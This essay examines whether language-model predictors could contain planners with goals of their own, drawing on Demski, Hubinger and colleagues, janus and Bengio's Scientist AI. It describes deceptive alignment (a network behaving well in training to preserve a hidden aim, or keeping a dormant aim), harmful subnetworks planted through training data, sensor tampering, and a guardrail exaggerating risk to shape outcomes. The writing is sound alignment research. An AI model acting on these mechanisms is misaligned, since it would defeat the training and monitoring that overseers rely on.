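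In the other design, the search controls the output. The network represents its own situation and a goal, and it searches for the probabilities that would best serve that goal. It might still give b6 a probability of 0.7, but only because an accurate prediction served the goal in that case. The two networks could make identical predictions throughout training and different ones afterwards.

A tool search can also cover a very narrow domain. A commenter under *Myopia Mythology* suggests that a chess AI's preferences concern an abstract chessboard rather than the physical world. Such a planner could look fifty moves ahead without representing the computer it runs on, and nothing outside the game could help or hinder its plan.

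Abram Demski, the alignment researcher who wrote that post, draws a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. He notes that the 2019 definition covers selection, which means looking through possibilities and picking one, but leaves out control. A thermostat is a control process that moves a room towards a temperature without comparing possible futures. A network could likewise steer without searching, or the reverse.

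Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that safety researchers should worry about systems that don't search as well as those that do, because two systems that are equally effective at reaching a harmful goal are equally concerning. He describes a continuum from brute-force search, through search with shortcuts and methods such as calculus that go straight to a solution, to decision trees and lookup tables. It is hard to say where on this continuum search ends. So even if stored evaluations let a predictor avoid planning, it could still steer outcomes toward a goal.

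Demski's first definition of a learned controller included any effective strategy, and another researcher objected that this covered every competent system. Demski then excluded systems that are "totally myopic". He argues that a highly competent question-answering system of this kind doesn't systematically push the world in any direction, even if its answers are not the ones its developers wanted. He leaves open what total myopia should mean. Of the properties called myopia, consequence-blindness fits his example best, because it rules out steering the world no matter how far ahead the system computes.

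*Myopia Mythology* offers a reason to expect far-sighted and myopic parts in the same system. An agent with distant goals needs a model of the world, and that model should be myopic, answering each question as accurately as it can, regardless of what the agent would like to be true. A commenter gives an example of the reverse, a myopic system with far-sighted parts. Scientists may make long plans to get money, power and status, but the incentives of science are supposed to turn those plans into accurate results.

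Demski introduces the post as "more crazy" than his earlier ones, and another commenter asked for a more rigorous argument. The example of science is still useful because it also shows how the arrangement can fail. A scientist who can fake data undetected may put their career ahead of accuracy. Similarly, a planner with private aims is harmless while the rest of the network checks its answers against the data, but less so if it can influence the output in situations that training never covered.

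### The argument from a shared planner

The strongest reason to expect a general planner is that a network has limited capacity, and one planner shared across subjects would need fewer parameters than a separate planner for each. Text records people planning in many subjects. Suppose predicting it requires planning in 1,000 of them. Separate planners of 10 million parameters each would take 10 billion parameters. A general planner of 100 million parameters, with another million per subject to translate problems into a form it can use, would take 1.1 billion.

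The rest of the argument follows from generality:

1. A shared planner must accept many different goals, since chess players, lawyers and engineers want different things.
2. It will therefore probably work for some goals that no target in the text ever had.
3. If another part of the network supplied such a goal, the planner would pursue it as competently as it predicts a chess move.
4. Training may produce a competent planner before it has settled what the planner is for, so the wrong goal could get there first.

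Experiments so far give little support to the premise that networks contain a general planner. Leela's look-ahead depends partly on attention heads that track the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes using features for particular words, and the transformers trained on graphs merge sets of reachable nodes. These mechanisms are all specific to their tasks, but researchers used methods suited to each task and could have missed something more general.

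Ordinary text may also offer too little reward for a general planner that looks far ahead. If OpenAI's loss for GPT-4, about 0.91, is in nats per token, the model typically gives the ten tokens that actually come next a combined probability of about 1 in 9,000, so following one possible continuation word by word soon becomes useless. Looking ahead is easier in chess, where a good move may leave only one sensible reply. A predictor of prose gains more from a rough idea of where the text is heading, which it can often get without comparing plans.

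The premise is more plausible when a model writes out its plans. A reasoning model can plan a proof, a program or a holiday in the same language, taking the goal from the text in its context. But developers have also trained such models to achieve results, so a general planner in their written reasoning is weak evidence of what prediction alone produces.

Even if the premise is true, a planner that can accept any goal need not have one of its own. Navigation software can find a route to any address, but it has no preferred destination. Anyone making the argument still has to explain where the extra goal would come from and why training would leave it in place.

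### Goals that change with the text

Training on varied text selects strongly against a planner with a single fixed goal. In a chess record, White and Black have opposite goals, so a planner that always worked for White would predict Black's moves badly. Suppose Black plays the best defence 80% of the time, but a planner working for White gives this move a probability of only 0.05. The expected loss on Black's moves is then 2.41 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.50. Averaged over both players, the excess loss is almost 1 nat per move, more than forty times the improvement from adding search when Jacob and colleagues predicted the moves of the strongest players in their chess test.

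An accurate predictor therefore has to treat the goal as an input. Existing systems already treat similar facts about the target this way. Allie adjusts its predictions to the ratings given at the start of each game, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer infers from each new record where an expert would go. Both systems get this information from their input, and their results don't require them to have goals of their own.

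A network that used much of its computation to plan for a separate aim would also have less left for prediction, and training would tend to repurpose the parameters that did this planning. If the plans also changed the network's output, they would directly make its predictions worse.

These penalties weigh against an aim that is always active, but very little against one that is nearly always dormant. An aim that distorts one prediction in a billion, adding 2.4 nats of loss when it does, adds an average of 0.0000000024 nats per token. That is a millionth of the gain from finding deep moves when they make up one token in 1,000, and almost too small to affect training. If the network recognised training and predicted accurately until it was over, the aim would add no loss during training.

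### What situational awareness adds

That last case is deceptive alignment. Demski lists Hubinger's conditions for it:

- The network contains a learned optimiser.
- The optimiser's objective differs from the training objective.
- That objective stretches across many rounds of training.
- The network understands the training process and its own place in it.
- It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective.

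A predictor trained only on chess records might meet the first two conditions, since a planner choosing moves for White already has an objective other than log loss. It meets none of the others, because White's objective ends with the game and the network could not learn from the records that it is in training.

A language model's training text, by contrast, can include explanations of language models, of training and of deceptive alignment itself. The fourth condition is then much easier to meet, and janus's post describes structures that "become situationally aware" in this sense. But knowing about training doesn't give a predictor an objective that extends beyond training. A predictor can use facts about itself as it uses facts about chess, for example to recognise that a language model wrote the page it is reading. Situational awareness would make an existing long-range aim more dangerous,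 but it wouldn't explain how the aim arose.

Demski describes one way a planner's own goal might persist through training. Suppose a network stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to plan. Training can then improve its score by correcting the goal or by adding knowledge. Once the network has enough knowledge to infer that good behaviour in training serves its goal, whatever the goal is, more knowledge improves the score and the goal stays as it is.

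The story depends on a separately stored goal. Demski argues that without one, a network has little reason to be *systematically* misaligned. It might pick up one bad habit in training, but we wouldn't expect its next bad habit to serve the same end. Researchers can therefore look for a stored goal, although Demski doesn't think its absence justifies ignoring a system.

He also considers whether deception might be present from the start. According to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, a large network with random parameters already contains smaller networks suited to the task, and training mostly finds and strengthens them. A second training method could produce the same behaviour on ordinary data but harmful behaviour on a few special inputs, much as attackers can do by planting examples in the training data. If the hypothesis also holds for this method, the harmful small network was there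 before training began, and ordinary training would not select against it because it does equally well on ordinary data.

Demski devised this argument to discredit some versions of the hypothesis because he found its conclusion silly, though he later became less sure that it was. Its weak point is that it gives no reason why training should pick a harmful network from the huge number of small ones that would fit the ordinary data and differ elsewhere. A commenter adds that deception has to be fairly skilful before it helps. Just as people who lie badly gain nothing from trying, a network with a slight tendency to deceive wouldn't reduce its loss by doing so, and training wouldn't strengthen the tendency.

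For a model trained purely on existing text, the least explained of Hubinger's conditions for deceptive alignment is an objective that stretches across training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes that condition easier to satisfy because it rewards a network for pursuing distant results. Finding deceptive alignment in a model trained that way therefore wouldn't show that prediction had caused it.

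### Is prediction an easy aim to instil?

A more optimistic view is that training on prediction tends to produce a network that only predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is simple. To aim at prediction, a network needs a model of the world, which it must learn anyway, and a way to pick out the next observation. A network that aimed to be helpful would instead need some representation of people's interests, which are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong.

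They compare the training text to the output of a camera. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into text, including what people post on the Internet and how developers collect and filter it. The model infers hidden facts about the world from the text so far and predicts what this camera will record next.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a predictor is myopic, meaning that it doesn't steer events. It wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it were predicting an agent that would do that.

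This describes the network they hope for, and they don't claim that training guarantees it. They list other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They write that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, since it could behave in any way on unfamiliar input. They are also unsure whether the description still fits after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

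The argument from simplicity is stronger against some of these alternatives than others. A network that predicts text to gain power needs an extra goal, and it must also infer that predicting text serves that goal. But "maximise accuracy over the long run" is hardly more complicated than "predict the next token accurately". On a fixed file, both objectives lead to the same predictions, so the data don't favour either one.

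### The predictor and the characters it predicts

janus's 2022 essay *Simulators* explains why a model that writes like an agent need not be one. It separates the simulator, which is the system that predicts, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear in its predictions. The laws of physics apply equally to a thief and a police officer without favouring either. In a similar way, a language model can continue a dialogue between the two and give each of them suitable plans.

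The essay's *prediction orthogonality thesis* holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. Hubinger and colleagues think the thesis is basically right and expect that people can direct a predictor towards many different ends by choosing what it predicts.

On one view, a capable predictor needs a model of a writer's surroundings, because these affect what the writer says, so it can't simulate only one person at a time. It would probably represent the writer's immediate environment in detail and more distant things roughly. To predict the record of a negotiation, for instance, it has to anticipate two lawyers with opposed goals, their clients and perhaps a judge. It can't adopt all of these people's aims, and adopting one lawyer's would make it worse at predicting the other.

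The same model can look more or less able depending on the text, because the character it is predicting limits what it shows. Demski expected GPT-3 to continue a text full of spelling mistakes with more spelling mistakes, and to some extent to do the same with mistakes in reasoning. He described this as the model "hiding its intelligence" in small ways.

Demski proposed training a model to predict which answers get the most votes on question-and-answer websites, then using its scores to train GPT-3 further. If GPT-3 began to give better answers than any in the website data, he would conclude that it had known them all along. He would count this as evidence of an inner optimiser, and the more successful the training was, the more the result would worry him.

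Demski is right that such a result would reveal hidden ability, but it would be much weaker evidence of an inner optimiser. A faithful predictor leaves out information the writer wouldn't have had, even if the predictor contains it. Demski points out that image classifiers also contain more information about pictures than their labels reveal, and that hidden information doesn't imply an optimiser. He attributes GPT-3's hidden information to its training objective, which was to imitate text rather than give the most useful answer.

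Evidence about aims would have to come from a different comparison. Suppose researchers changed the activations that represent White's goal in a chess record so that White seemed to be trying to lose. If the goal is an input to the prediction, the probabilities for White's moves should change to match, while Black's should change only where White's new behaviour affects Black. An aim of the network's own, by contrast, would have a similar influence in texts about chess, law and cookery, whoever the characters were, and would remain when researchers changed the characters' goals. Hanna and Ameisen's idea of tracing a broad action back through the network could be a way to look for such an aim.

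### Harmful predictions from a harmless predictor

Even a predictor with no aims of its own will reproduce the plans of a power-hungry target as accurately as it can. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence. That person's advice would be untrustworthy, even though the person is neither malign nor superintelligent.

How much harm such a prediction does depends on what people connect it to. If it is only displayed on a screen, it is just text. But a developer can build a loop in which the model predicts an agent's next action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text for the next prediction. The predictor may be as indifferent to consequences as before, but the loop as a whole pursues the character's goal, adapts when something goes wrong, and could resist interference if the character would.

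People can cause a similar problem by using a predictor to choose their own actions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. The camera may show a diamond because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. Someone who always picks the action after which the camera is most likely to show a diamond may therefore pick one that tampers with the camera. The tampering then results from how the person chose the action, even though the model predicted accurately.

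Their own proposal is to choose carefully what the model predicts. A prompt conditions the model on certain words appearing in the text, and the model infers what kind of world would have produced them. Someone could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report that appears a year later. To predict the report, the model has to anticipate the year of work in between, which would need a great deal of look-ahead, all of it directed at the researcher's goals.

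Conditioning a model on an event can bring in causes of that event that nobody intended. In one of their examples, the condition is that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it may predict that he has gone home to his family. If it has the information that he grew up there, it may predict that there has been an earthquake. So the same prompt can lead to a very different prediction as the model improves.

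They worry most about another AI being the cause. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of the technical reports it will see are by AI systems, and that AI reports are 50 times as likely as human reports to reach a certain level of brilliance. If a prompt specifies a report of that level, the probability that an AI wrote it rises from 5% to about 72%. If one in ten of those AIs were malign, the model would be predicting a malign author about 7% of the time, with no sign of this in the prompt.

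Asking for a human author helps only in part, because the model's prediction depends only on the text it is given. Including "New York Times" in a prompt establishes that those words appear, not that the newspaper published the article. Written reasoning calls for the same caution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a model's reasoning is a prediction of how some reasoner would think, we can trust it only as far as we trust that reasoner.

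### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions without having agency. It is meant to explain the world, not to act in it or to imitate and please people. One component generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both represent their uncertainty explicitly, which is supposed to prevent overconfident answers when several theories fit. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to speed up research and as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high.

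A system that estimates whether statements are true avoids some of the problems that come from imitating characters. A language model continues a text as its author might, so a prompt that suggests a malign author can produce a malign plan. The estimator has no author to imitate, so it would describe a power-seeking agent's plan only when asked about such an agent.

Using a predictor to judge whether an agent's long plan will do harm still raises the question of aims. The predictor has to anticipate what the agent will do next and how people will respond, and for unfamiliar plans that may take as much look-ahead as the agent used. The proposal therefore depends on the planner inside the predictor remaining a tool for answering questions. If the system chose its answers for their effects, an uncertain answer would offer no protection.

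The guardrail's estimates also affect events. When it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. Suppose developers trained the system on the outcomes of the actions it had allowed, and the training also rewarded it for influencing which outcomes occurred. An action with a 30% chance of harm adds at least 0.61 nats of expected loss if it goes ahead and nothing if the guardrail blocks it, so the system would do better by exaggerating the risk until the action was blocked. An action with a 1% chance of harm could go ahead with an expected loss of only 0.06 nats. To prevent this exaggeration, the developers would have to stop training from rewarding that influence, for example by using only records that the system's own answers had not shaped.
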